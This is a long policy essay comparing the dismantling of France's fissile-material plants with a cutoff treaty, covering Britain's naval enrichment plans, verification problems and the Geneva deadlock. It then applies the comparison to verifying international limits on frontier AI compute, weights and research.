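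The plan met immediate opposition. Mona Neubaur, the Green economy minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, whose ministry supervises the Gronau plant, said the reports left her stunned, according to Wyputta (2026), in *Atomare Rüstung*. She objected to spending so much on a company that was turning from energy towards military uses. Anti-nuclear groups accused the government of joining an arms race.

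None of these reports describes a German decision on the British request. But a government that wanted to stop the request could have said so in the summer, without spending €4 billion. The purchase looks more like preparation for a company with a military role. It would also give Berlin a direct vote in Urenco, and through Urenco in ETC. Until now, Berlin has had to work through two energy companies that wanted to sell their stakes. A later German government with different views could use that direct vote against Britain.

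### Low-enriched or weapon-grade?

Press reports differ on what Britain wants Urenco to make. *De Stentor*'s headline refers to low-enriched uranium for the British forces. umweltFAIRaendern writes that enrichment is to rise to almost 20%, for submarines and new types of civil reactor. The Panel expects weapon-grade uranium because British submarine reactors use it.

The Panel is almost certainly right about the final product. A core designed for weapon-grade uranium cannot simply take fuel enriched to 20%. It would have to be much larger or need refuelling, and Britain has given no sign of redesigning its reactors. umweltFAIRaendern may have confused the naval plan with a civil one. The UK Government's February 2026 *Statement on civil nuclear fuel use* describes an investment of up to £300 million in fuel for advanced civil reactors, enriched to just under 20%. Of this, £196 million has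 gone to Urenco for a plant that should supply customers from 2031.

Both descriptions could nevertheless be true if the work has two stages. Urenco could enrich the uranium part of the way and a separate military plant could finish it, much as Nott proposed in 1982 with the Americans doing the second part. This would keep weapon-grade uranium out of the civil company, which should make the Dutch and German partners more comfortable. It would also leave very little for the military plant to do:

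| Uranium supplied to the military plant | SWU still needed per kg at 93% | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 200 | None |
| Power-station fuel, 4% | 52 | 74% |
| Capenhurst trial, 7% | 36 | 82% |
| Advanced reactor fuel, 19.75% | 17 | 92% |

(The calculation assumes 0.3% waste at the civil plant, and that the military plant returns its leftover uranium at natural enrichment.)

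A military plant supplied with uranium at 19.75% would need only about 1,700 SWU a year to produce 100 kg of weapon-grade uranium. Nobody has announced such a scheme. If Britain chose it, Urenco would do more than nine-tenths of the enrichment work but could truthfully say that it made only low-enriched uranium.

### Can Britain prove that the moratorium holds?

The British government says the moratorium stands because it never covered submarine fuel. Taken literally, this is correct. Britain also has no obvious reason to divert uranium from its navy to weapons, since it has enough plutonium for 800 warheads and a ceiling of 260.

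Other governments will find it harder than before to check Britain's moratorium on HEU production. While Britain had no plant that could make HEU, the moratorium needed almost no verification. An operating plant could supply HEU for submarines or warheads, and only the declared purpose would differ. At 12 kg for a simple weapon, the 100 kg a year in the earlier example would be enough for eight weapons a year.

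France and Russia also enrich uranium for their navies during their moratoria, but the Panel points out that neither needs weapon-grade material for this. French naval fuel is low-enriched, and Russian fuel is thought to be HEU below weapon grade. Uranium enriched to 93% would be the normal product of a British naval plant, but an inspector who found it leaving a French plant would know that something was wrong.

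Inspectors could monitor the enrichment plant itself, because they already know how to measure what goes into and comes out of centrifuges. Britain could let them do so at a military plant, as it does at Capenhurst. The next stage is harder to monitor, because workers there turn the uranium into fuel of a secret design. The fuel is then sealed in a core for 25 years or more, inside a submarine that no inspector may board, and afterwards it is too radioactive to handle. Britain could let inspectors weigh sealed containers as they enter the fuel factory and compare the total with the number of cores that leave. But to interpret that comparison, they would need to know how much uranium a core contains, which the navy wants to keep secret.

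Small accounting errors would also add up. Over 25 years the plant in the example would make 2.5 tonnes, so a 1% uncertainty in the accounts would amount to 25 kg, enough for two simple weapons. This would matter little militarily, since Britain already has 22 tonnes. It would matter more if Britain asked other countries to accept accounts of the same quality for their own naval fuel.

A later government could also change the use of material after it is produced. The United States has been turning HEU from its weapons programme into submarine fuel for three decades, and the reverse is physically possible. Hurd's 1995 statement does not clearly rule out making HEU for submarines and reassigning it to warheads years later. Britain could easily close that gap by declaring that uranium from the new plant will never go into weapons, and by keeping a separate, published account of it. So far it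 has promised only that the project will respect the moratorium. The United States will face the same problem once its naval enrichment begins.

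## Can dismantling take the place of a treaty?

The proposed Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty could give inspectors the right to check what happens to Britain's submarine fuel. In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate the treaty but has not settled any of its articles since. France stopped production at Pierrelatte fifteen months after that agreement, without waiting for a treaty.

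France has never argued that demolition makes the treaty unnecessary, and it regularly asks for both. But after 31 years without a treaty, it is natural to wonder whether states could simply follow the French example instead. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. A cutoff treaty aims to stop states from making new fissile material for weapons.
2. A state without production plants cannot make any.
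3. Rebuilding the plants would take years, and other states would notice.

If all three are true, a state that dismantles its plants achieves the treaty's aim by itself.

### Old stocks and other states

Many governments think a treaty should cover existing material as well as new production. In November 2025 Cuba's delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that uncontrolled stocks could still go into new weapons. Egypt's delegate asked for "a fissile material treaty and not a fissile material cut off treaty", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

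Frank Barnaby, a former director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, had quantified this argument in the monthly digest Disarmament Diplomacy in 1996, the same month President Chirac announced the end of production. He estimated that the world had 1,900 tonnes of military highly enriched uranium (HEU), about 1,500 tonnes of it outside active weapons. At his average of 15 kg per weapon, those 1,500 tonnes were enough for another 100,000 weapons. France's plan to build more warheads from its existing stock suggests he was right to worry.

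Dismantling production plants leaves existing stocks untouched, but a defender of dismantling could reply that the proposed treaties do too. The draft that France submitted in 2015 covers only future production, as does an American draft from 2006.

The objection that a cutoff treaty was never mainly about France is harder to answer. Barnaby wrote that production had ended or was ending in all five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and that this was why they were willing to ban it. The treaty would make the most difference in countries still producing fissile material, such as India and Pakistan, and demolishing Pierrelatte did not slow their production.

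Suppose India and Pakistan both wanted to stop producing fissile material rather than keep competing. Neither would want to demolish its plants first, because it would fall behind if the other carried on. Each would want the other to act at the same time and let inspectors confirm it, and an agreement to do that would be a treaty. Dismantling alone is therefore an option mainly for states that, like France, no longer need their plants.

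### Plants with other uses

A country can also dismantle all its military plants and still be able to make weapon material in civil ones, as France could at Georges Besse II and La Hague.

Barnaby thought a cutoff would be much less effective if it left out civil plutonium. He expected the amount separated from power-station fuel to match the military stock, then about 230 tonnes, by the end of 1996. About three-quarters of the world's separated plutonium is now held outside weapon stocks.

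A state could demolish its civil plants too, but few countries with nuclear power would accept that, because they would have to buy enriched fuel abroad. Keeping the plants running under safeguards is more practical, but it requires an agreement with the inspectors.

France already relies on agreements of this kind. Georges Besse II is the plant that could most easily replace Pierrelatte, and the barriers to making uranium for warheads there are Euratom safeguards and the Treaty of Cardiff rather than demolition.

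Naval fuel creates a similar problem. A state could demolish every plant that served its warheads and still build one for its submarines. Britain now intends to build such a plant, though it has not demolished any as a disarmament measure. A cutoff treaty on the lines of the UN's 1993 resolution would not forbid this either, but negotiators could write rules for it, such as a duty to declare how much HEU enters the fuel factory. Demolishing its own plants does not let a government impose such rules on other states.

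### Would anyone notice a new plant?

A new diffusion plant would be easy to spot, but a centrifuge plant is harder to spot because it needs little space or power. The record of finding centrifuge plants is mixed. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, before the plant had started up. North Korea's centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, by contrast, surprised its first foreign visitors.

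The standard for a shutdown that is hard enough to reverse was that rearming should take longer than noticing and responding combined. Dismantling lengthens the time needed to rearm, while inspections shorten the time needed to notice. Here is an example with invented figures:

| | Without inspectors | With inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build a small centrifuge plant and make enough HEU | 24 months | 24 months |
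| Time for others to be sure of it | 18 months | 3 months |
| Time to agree on a response and carry it out | 12 months | 12 months |
| Margin | 6 months too late | 9 months to spare |

Demolition could also provide a safe margin if rebuilding took the state four or five years. It may take that long in a country that has lost all its nuclear industry. A country that already makes or buys centrifuges can rebuild too quickly for the delay to make up for slow detection.

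Even when one government is sure of what it has found, others may not believe it. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny. The test-ban treaty provides for inspectors who could visit a suspected site, but only once it enters into force. Similarly, a French minister accused of secretly enriching uranium could deny it or arrange another tour, but no inspector would have the general right of access needed to settle the matter.

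### What a treaty adds

A treaty can create duties for other states and define exactly what its members are giving up. In Barnaby's article, the minimum version of a cutoff would cover plutonium with more than 93% plutonium-239 and uranium enriched to over 90%, while a broader version would cover nearly all plutonium and any uranium enriched above 20%. Under the minimum version, a country could enrich uranium to 85% and use it in a bomb without breaking the rules.

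Agreed definitions might also have prevented some of the confusion over France's 2010 claim that it had "dismantled" all its plants. No text defined the word, so no other state could say that France had misused it.

But definitions are hard to negotiate. Walker (2024), in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation*, gives an example from his 35 years in the British Foreign Office's arms control research unit. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies lighter rules to old munitions, so inspectors need to know whether an old shell is still usable. An ammunition expert can often tell by looking for rust or a bent driving band (the metal ring that grips the gun barrel), but the commission responsible for setting the criteria could not agree on them. The inspectors used criteria supplied by a few member states instead, and the system still worked.

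The Convention also lets any member request a "challenge inspection" at any facility in another member state that it suspects of breaking the rules. Its negotiators added this because routine inspections could never cover every plant capable of making a chemical weapon. Members must make the banned activities crimes under their own law. Britain normally does not ratify a treaty until Parliament has passed any law needed to carry it out. By contrast, the French programming law of 1996 did not make it a crime to produce fissile material.

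A treaty also sets rules for leaving. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the Security Council. In 1993, American diplomats used the notice period to persuade North Korea to suspend its first withdrawal. A government ending a moratorium has no such duty, so it could restart production without telling anyone or announce the decision only afterwards.

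### What dismantling adds

The strongest argument for dismantling is that a government can do it without anyone else's consent. France did most of the dismantling at Pierrelatte while the treaty made almost no progress.

The effects of demolition can also outlast the policy that led to it. Iran took both reversible and less reversible steps under its 2015 nuclear agreement. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and stored them. It also took out the core vessel of its heavy-water reactor at Arak and filled the vessel's openings with concrete. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran reinstalled centrifuges, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. The Arak reactor never started up. The concrete is not the whole explanation, because Iran had been redesigning the reactor, but one would expect stored equipment to return to use more readily than disabled equipment.

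Iran took both steps because an agreement required them. France acted alone, which few governments with working plants have shown any wish to do. A government that wants to demolish its plants doesn't need an international consensus, but it may need a bargain with other states before it wants to.

A cutoff treaty could ban production and still allow its members to keep their old plants in working order. A member that withdrew could then restart production within months, which is a good reason for the treaty itself to require dismantling.

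### The treaty's 31 years

The mandate of March 1995 left open whether a treaty should cover existing stocks, a dispute that is still unresolved. Gerald Shannon, the Canadian ambassador, had consulted delegations for over a year. Some wanted a treaty on future production only, while others wanted to include material already made. His mandate called for a ban on production but stated that it "does not preclude any delegation" from raising stocks. Disarmament Diplomacy printed Barnaby's remark that some might call this a fudge.

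In February 1996 the negotiating committee still did not exist. Barnaby expected little to happen until the test-ban talks were over, because many delegations in Geneva were too small to negotiate two major treaties at once. The committee met briefly in 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, but it lapsed at the end of that year's session.

In May 2006 the United States submitted a complete draft treaty. It provided for no international inspections, so each country would have had to rely on its own intelligence. Many other governments found this unacceptable, since the 1995 mandate called for a treaty that was "internationally and effectively verifiable".

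The best chance came on 29 May 2009, when the Conference on Disarmament adopted a work programme by consensus. France welcomed it because it included a working group to negotiate the treaty. Pakistan then prevented the group from starting. According to Reaching Critical Will's *No action on CD/1952*, by 2013 Pakistan had blocked every draft work programme presented since 2009. In 2013 Pakistan was ready to accept a weaker programme, which neither promised nor ruled out any outcome, but the Conference took no action on it.

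Pakistan objects to a treaty that leaves out existing stocks. India has more plutonium, so a ban on future production alone would make Pakistan's disadvantage permanent. This concern is reasonable, and the French and American drafts do not address it. Including stocks might persuade Pakistan to join, but it would probably drive away some of the five recognised nuclear powers, who do not want to negotiate over their own reserves.

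France submitted its own draft in April 2015. Unlike the American one, it provided for international verification, but it excluded existing stocks. France may have hoped that a finished text would be easier to discuss than an abstract mandate. The deadlock continued because the draft did not resolve the disagreement between countries about scope.

Since then the Conference has mostly discussed how to organize its talks. In 2022 it set up subsidiary bodies to deal with its agenda items, but only for that year's session (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The agenda it adopted for 2026 lists seven subjects and does not name the cutoff treaty (Conference on Disarmament, 2026). The treaty would come under the first subject, nuclear disarmament and the end of the nuclear arms race.

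The treaty still has very wide support outside Geneva. In 2025 the General Assembly approved a text on it by 166 votes to 2, with 9 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). But Egypt's delegate described the text as a decision "to maintain the agenda item". Britain, the European Union and 17 other states, including Albania, Argentina and Cameroon, sponsored *Towards a treaty banning the production of fissile material*, a working paper for the 2026 NPT conference.

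Willing states could move the talks elsewhere, as campaigners did with the ban on landmines. But the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) calls the Conference on Disarmament the only appropriate forum for a cutoff treaty and accepts the 1995 mandate. Keeping the talks there gives Pakistan a veto in practice, and it may suit China to let another state do the blocking. A treaty negotiated without China, India and Pakistan would mostly bind countries that have already stopped production.

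Pakistan held the Conference's presidency for part of 2026. According to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026), its ambassador warned against blaming the long impasse on the Conference's machinery, since the same body had negotiated successfully under essentially the same rules. He has a point, because the consensus rule did not prevent agreement on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. But the rule also allows a single government to block the talks, as Pakistan had been doing since 2009.

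### Treaties that came with demolition

Some disarmament measures have combined a legal promise with physical destruction, although not always in the same document.

| | What went | Who looked | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| France's Pacific test site | Test installations | An international expert mission, 1996–98 | Site still closed; test-ban treaty not in force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997 | Weapons and the plants that made them, apart from some converted plants | International inspectors | Declared stocks gone by 2023; Syria's declaration incomplete |
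| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in force 1988 | 2,692 missiles and their launchers | American and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors until 2001 | Treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile |

France ratified the test-ban treaty in April 1998 and also dismantled its test site in the Pacific. The treaty bans test explosions but lets members keep their test sites. In a 2010 paper, France said it "cannot carry out further nuclear testing" because it no longer had a site.

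The paper also presents the closure as open to international verification and mentions that an expert mission examined the site. It later explains that the mission's task was to assess the environmental effects of the tests. The experts had unrestricted access for far longer than the one-day visitors to Pierrelatte. Their work is good evidence that France was open about the site, but because they were there to study contamination, it is only indirect evidence that the site could not be used again.

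A test site is also easier to replace than an enrichment plant. It consists mainly of deep holes in suitable rock, with measuring instruments and a base for the staff. In May 2018 North Korea blew up the tunnels at its test site in front of foreign journalists, and by 2022 satellite images showed it digging back into one of them. France would find it harder to start again, mostly because it would have to persuade people in Polynesia or in France itself to accept a new site near them.

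Even so, the demolition has held up better than the treaty. According to Rauf's *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026), nine countries whose ratification the treaty needs have still not ratified it, including the United States, China and Russia. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Lederer reports that both Russia and the United States threatened to resume testing in late 2025. The American threat was credible because the United States still has a test site in Nevada. If it had closed the site in the 1990s, it would have needed years of preparation and a new budget before it could test.

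The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest existing model for a cutoff treaty that includes dismantling. It defines destruction as converting chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" to a form unsuitable for making weapons. Walker explains that the negotiators probably used "essentially" to mean that reversing the destruction would be harder than starting again. For example, a chemist could recover arsenic from destroyed lewisite, a blister agent, and make more of it, but using fresh ingredients would be easier. The crushed barriers from Pierrelatte would pass the same test.

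The rules for plants require more than France did. Members have to destroy both the equipment and the buildings, whereas France left the shells at Pierrelatte standing. With approval, a member can instead convert a plant to peaceful production, but it must accept inspections for ten years. The text lets members decide what checks follow. Russia wanted none, but other states wanted some, and in 2012 they compromised on at least one more inspection and five more years of monitoring.

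A similar rule would suit uranium plants well. Most countries would rather convert an enrichment plant than demolish it, and a converted plant is the easiest to convert back. Fifteen years of monitoring would be too short, though, because an enrichment plant can be reconverted for as long as it runs. For the chemical industry, the Convention handles this problem by requiring declarations and inspections, with no time limit, at plants that handle the most relevant substances.

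The Chemical Weapons Convention has not worked everywhere. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over its declared stock, but inspectors found its declaration incomplete and later blamed Syrian forces for further attacks. Disagreement over Syria also prevented the Convention's 2018 and 2023 review conferences from adopting a final declaration. No member has used its right to request a challenge inspection. Still, the Convention gave inspectors a legal basis for going back to Syria with questions, which a voluntary demolition would not have done.

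In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. A protocol set out the permitted methods, including burning or exploding the rocket stages and cutting up the launchers, while inspectors from the other side watched. Each country could first remove the nuclear device and the guidance system, so the fissile material went back into its stocks.

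All the missiles had been destroyed by June 1991. The right to inspect ended ten years later, but the ban remained in force. American intelligence believes that Russia began testing a new banned missile in the late 2000s. Russia denied breaking the treaty, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. The ban failed after inspections had ended, even though the old missiles were never rebuilt. Both countries still had engineers and factories that made other missiles, so they could develop new ones. Like the centrifuges at Georges Besse II, these factories had legitimate uses.

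### Did other states follow France?

In December 2008, during France's presidency of the European Union, the EU adopted a disarmament plan that called on other states to dismantle their production plants. France described the call in different ways. In one 2010 paper, it said all states concerned should "dismantle their production capacities" (France). In another, sixteen days later, it also accepted converting plants to make material "for non-explosive use only" (France).

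The shorter version would require Russia to scrap enrichment plants that now supply power stations, while the longer version would let Russia keep them. The longer version would also allow a country to use a former weapons plant to make 93% enriched uranium for submarines. Neither version would have required France to give anything up, since it had already closed its own plants.

The call had some success. In May 2010 the NPT members, including all five recognised nuclear powers, adopted an action plan by consensus. Its eighteenth action encouraged states that had not yet done so to start dismantling such plants or converting them to peaceful uses. This was probably the closest any agreed text came to following the French example. It did not require states to act, but "peaceful uses" was stricter than the EU's wording and excluded the production of naval fuel.

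The three largest programmes provide no evidence that France's example had any practical effect. They include no known case of a country demolishing a plant it would otherwise have kept, or giving France as a reason for demolishing one.

The United States had stopped making plutonium for weapons by 1988 and has since demolished far more than France ever built. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, workers finished tearing down the K-25 diffusion building in 2013. At Hanford, they have enclosed most of the old plutonium reactors in steel and concrete, where they will stay for decades while the radiation falls. The government committed to cleaning up Hanford in a 1989 agreement with Washington state, seven years before Chirac's announcement. The only French influence that is easy to trace was commercial, as the engineers from Pierrelatte recommended their employers for the work at Oak Ridge.

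France could still say that it went further than the United States in one respect, because the United States has kept a weapons-era reprocessing plant running at Savannah River, though it now uses the plant for other purposes.

Russia kept its enrichment plants and sold their output to power companies. Its last plutonium reactors stayed open because they also heated nearby towns. In 1996 Barnaby expected them to close before the end of the decade, but the last one, at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia, ran until April 2010, closing after the United States helped pay for other sources of heat and power. A 1997 agreement between the two countries also required each to keep its closed production reactors shut and let the other check them. American money and a treaty explain the Russian closures much better than the French example.

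China appears to have stopped production before France did, but it has never promised not to resume. It has opened part of an unfinished underground plutonium complex at Fuling to tourists, much as France has put an exhibition inside G2. It is also building fast reactors and reprocessing plants for its power industry. American officials suspect that these could supply plutonium for its growing arsenal. In its April 2026 working paper, China called for negotiations on a cutoff treaty, but not for a moratorium or any dismantling in the meantime.

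There is no good evidence that France persuaded any of the three. Like France, they closed plants because they had enough material, and then decided what to do with the sites based on cost, contamination and civil demand. The French visits may have made demolition seem more normal to diplomats, but that would be very hard to show.

By 2026 even the diplomatic success of 2010 was in doubt. The first draft of a final document for the 2026 NPT conference mentioned both the dismantling or conversion of fissile material plants and moratoriums on production. Later drafts removed or weakened both passages, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear powers worked together to cut specific commitments from the text,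 which shrank from 13 pages to 8.

Neither account identifies who objected to the passage on dismantling. France had little reason to object because it had promoted the idea since 2008, but it had just announced a larger arsenal and may not have wanted to argue about disarmament language. China is a more likely opponent of a moratorium because it has always refused to declare one.

The conference adopted nothing, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran. The 2010 action plan is still in effect, but the next review conference will not take place until 2031.

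## What would be dismantled in the case of AI?

France could demolish Pierrelatte because the plant's only customer, the French military, no longer needed its product. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have no such plant to give up, because they train new models on the same kind of equipment that runs the models people already use.

To train a model, developers feed it enormous amounts of text and other data while a program adjusts billions of numbers, the model weights, until the results are good. They measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Inference means running a finished model to answer users. Training and inference both need AI chips, which *Verifying International Agreements on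 AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines as chips that efficiently carry out the computations for developing or using AI. Researchers often give the size of a group of chips in H100-equivalents, named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia.

The table lists what frontier AI development needs and roughly how long each item would take to replace. Only the decade for the chip industry is a published estimate. It comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American research group that believes superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans, could cause human extinction.

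| | Can inspectors count it? | Can they check its destruction? | Time to replace | Do permitted uses need it? | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Mostly | Yes | Months to a few years, while the factories run | Yes | Centrifuges |
| Data centres | Large ones | Yes | Probably one to three years | Yes | Enrichment plants and reactors |
| Chip factories and their machines | Yes, there are few | Yes | A decade or more, if all the chips went too | Yes | Makers of barriers and centrifuges |
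| Model weights | No | No | Minutes to copy, months to train again | Yes | Retained stocks of fissile material |
| Training methods | No | No | No time at all, once published | Some of them | Knowledge of how to enrich uranium |
| Skilled people | Roughly | Does not apply | Years | Yes | Plant operators and weapon designers |

### Chips and data centres

Inspectors would start with a fairly good count of the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China in general. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted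 for. That is about 5% of the total, whereas outside estimates of France's stock of highly enriched uranium are uncertain by about a quarter. But a million chips could fill ten data centres of 100,000 chips each, which Scher and colleagues count among the very largest.

Knowing who bought a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located the sites of only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites work well for finding data centres with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 10 megawatts. A data centre of that size has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10-megawatt limit on a single test, in which a computer program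 recognised every data centre above the limit and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Centrifuge plants are also hard to find because they use little power. One with Pierrelatte's capacity would draw only about as much as 1,700 H100s.

An inspector can easily verify that a chip is destroyed by noting its serial number and watching it go into a shredder. A report that a chip has been scrapped is harder to verify, because a government could declare 10,000 chips broken and move them to a hidden site. MIRI's draft therefore treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until an international body has certified their destruction, and forbids owners to destroy chips unsupervised.

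Data centres resemble Calder Hall more than Pierrelatte because they have two uses, training new models and running existing ones. A data centre looks the same from outside in either use, and demolishing it would stop both.

The nearest thing to a separate training plant is probably the network that connects the chips. According to Scher and colleagues, training with 2025 methods required much faster connections than inference, so slow cables would largely restrict a data centre to running existing models. Civil enrichment plants have a similar limit, because engineers would have to reconnect the cascades to produce weapon-grade uranium. But an owner could reinstall fast cables in much less time than France would need to manufacture new diffusion barriers, and better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the restriction.

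Destroying the chips would also be very expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, or $31,000 each. At that price, 20.2 million chips would cost about $630 billion, roughly a hundred times what France expected to spend on dismantling Pierrelatte and Marcoule. This figure is rough because chips vary in price. Unlike the French plants, which belonged to the state, most AI chips belong to companies. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property for public use.

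### The factories behind the chips

Shredding every AI chip would achieve little if factories kept making them, because the chips' owners could order more. It would be like crushing Pierrelatte's barriers while another factory was still making new ones.

The chip industry is unusually concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips come from a type of production line that probably only two or three of its plants have. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips.

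If both the existing chips and this industry were dismantled, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, which would give other countries plenty of time to intervene. They do not recommend this, because the same processes also produce other chips, such as those in smartphones, and because the world would lose the benefits of present AI. Under their draft agreement, inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Production would stop only at factories where this tracking was impossible or had not begun. The countries in charge of the agreement could also cap the number of chips made each year, so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw.

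A production halt might have more effect on chips than it did on plutonium, because the typical life cycle of an AI chip is only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues. Without new production, a stock of chips would shrink, as a stock of tritium does. It would probably shrink more slowly than current replacement rates suggest, because owners often retire chips when better ones arrive, and during a halt they would keep the old ones running.

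### A stock that anyone can copy

Model weights are the closest counterpart to the fissile material that France kept, because they remain usable after training stops. This is why Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous model. If one already existed, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

An AI model, unlike plutonium, can be copied. Anyone who takes plutonium from a store leaves a shortfall that inspectors can find in the accounts, but copying a file leaves no shortfall. An inspector can watch a technician wipe a disk but cannot establish that no other copy exists. One forgotten backup preserves the whole model, whereas an error in plutonium accounts corresponds to a limited number of bombs.

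Weights also take up little storage. A model with 120 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 60 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick or in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100. But serving millions of users takes many chips, so control over chips could still limit how widely someone used a stolen model.

### Methods and people

A training method cannot be demolished. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, a model design Google researchers published in 2017, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold. No government can undo that advance, so Scher and colleagues' draft restricts further research into better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips.

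Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent a 1946 American law that makes information about making nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen produces it. A similar rule for AI would be harder to enforce, because a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach, while using a new enrichment method requires a plant. They admit that such small efforts could be difficult to detect.

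Governments could keep track of at least some of the people. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the most relevant hardware companies employ about a million. The draft proposes interviews, monitoring of researchers' employment, and American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. It would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A gentler approach is for governments to pay researchers to do other work, modelled on a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

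Nuclear skills fade when a generation of workers retires, but AI skills may not. If a model can do AI research, some of the expertise is in its weights and would survive even if every researcher changed jobs.

### What do the proposals ask for?

MIRI's draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need none. Within 120 days, owners would have to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to one of these sites and use them remotely.

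The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and twice as many at 8-bit. With 16 chips working at half their maximum speed, that gives

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At this rate, an unmonitored cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

Inside the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips, which would lengthen the time a country needed to build superintelligence in secret or after leaving the agreement. They concluded that destroying them was not clearly worth losing all AI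 services, since they think inspectors can monitor the chips.

Other proposals also favour monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, including MIRI's draft and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and none of the types of measure they identify is the general destruction of hardware. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Four include switches that disable chips remotely, and only MIRI's draft moves chips into monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten mention dismantling only as one option for hidden chips that inspectors find, and their own last resort is to cut the power to a whole facility.

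In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the full text had not yet appeared.

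According to Sanders and Casar's official summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a new federal agency would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". Companies that broke the rules would face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The summary has no provision for destroying chips or data centres, so the agency would presumably destroy the model by deleting its weights. Weights are the component whose destruction is hardest to verify. The penalties might discourage a company from keeping a secret copy, but they would not help an inspector find one.

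Sanders had introduced another bill in March that would place a moratorium on building new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The moratorium would slow the growth in compute but would not close any existing data centre.

| | Existing chips and data centres | New ones | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Monitor them, move some smaller clusters, switch off any that inspectors cannot verify | Track chips from the factory; halt production where tracking is impossible | Old ones may keep running; ban on large training runs |
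| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, official summary | No provision for destruction | Export controls as one way to stop development abroad | Ban on superintelligence and supervised destruction of it; pause in advanced development |
| Data-centre bill of March 2026 | Keep running | Stop construction | No direct limit |

### How soon would lost capability return?

Destroying most of the chips would be a much larger step than any of these proposals, but its effect would wear off as training methods improved. Suppose that a fraction f of the world's AI compute survives, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. After t years, the surviving chips can do as much as f × g^t of the original stock could. The lost capability is back when this reaches 1:

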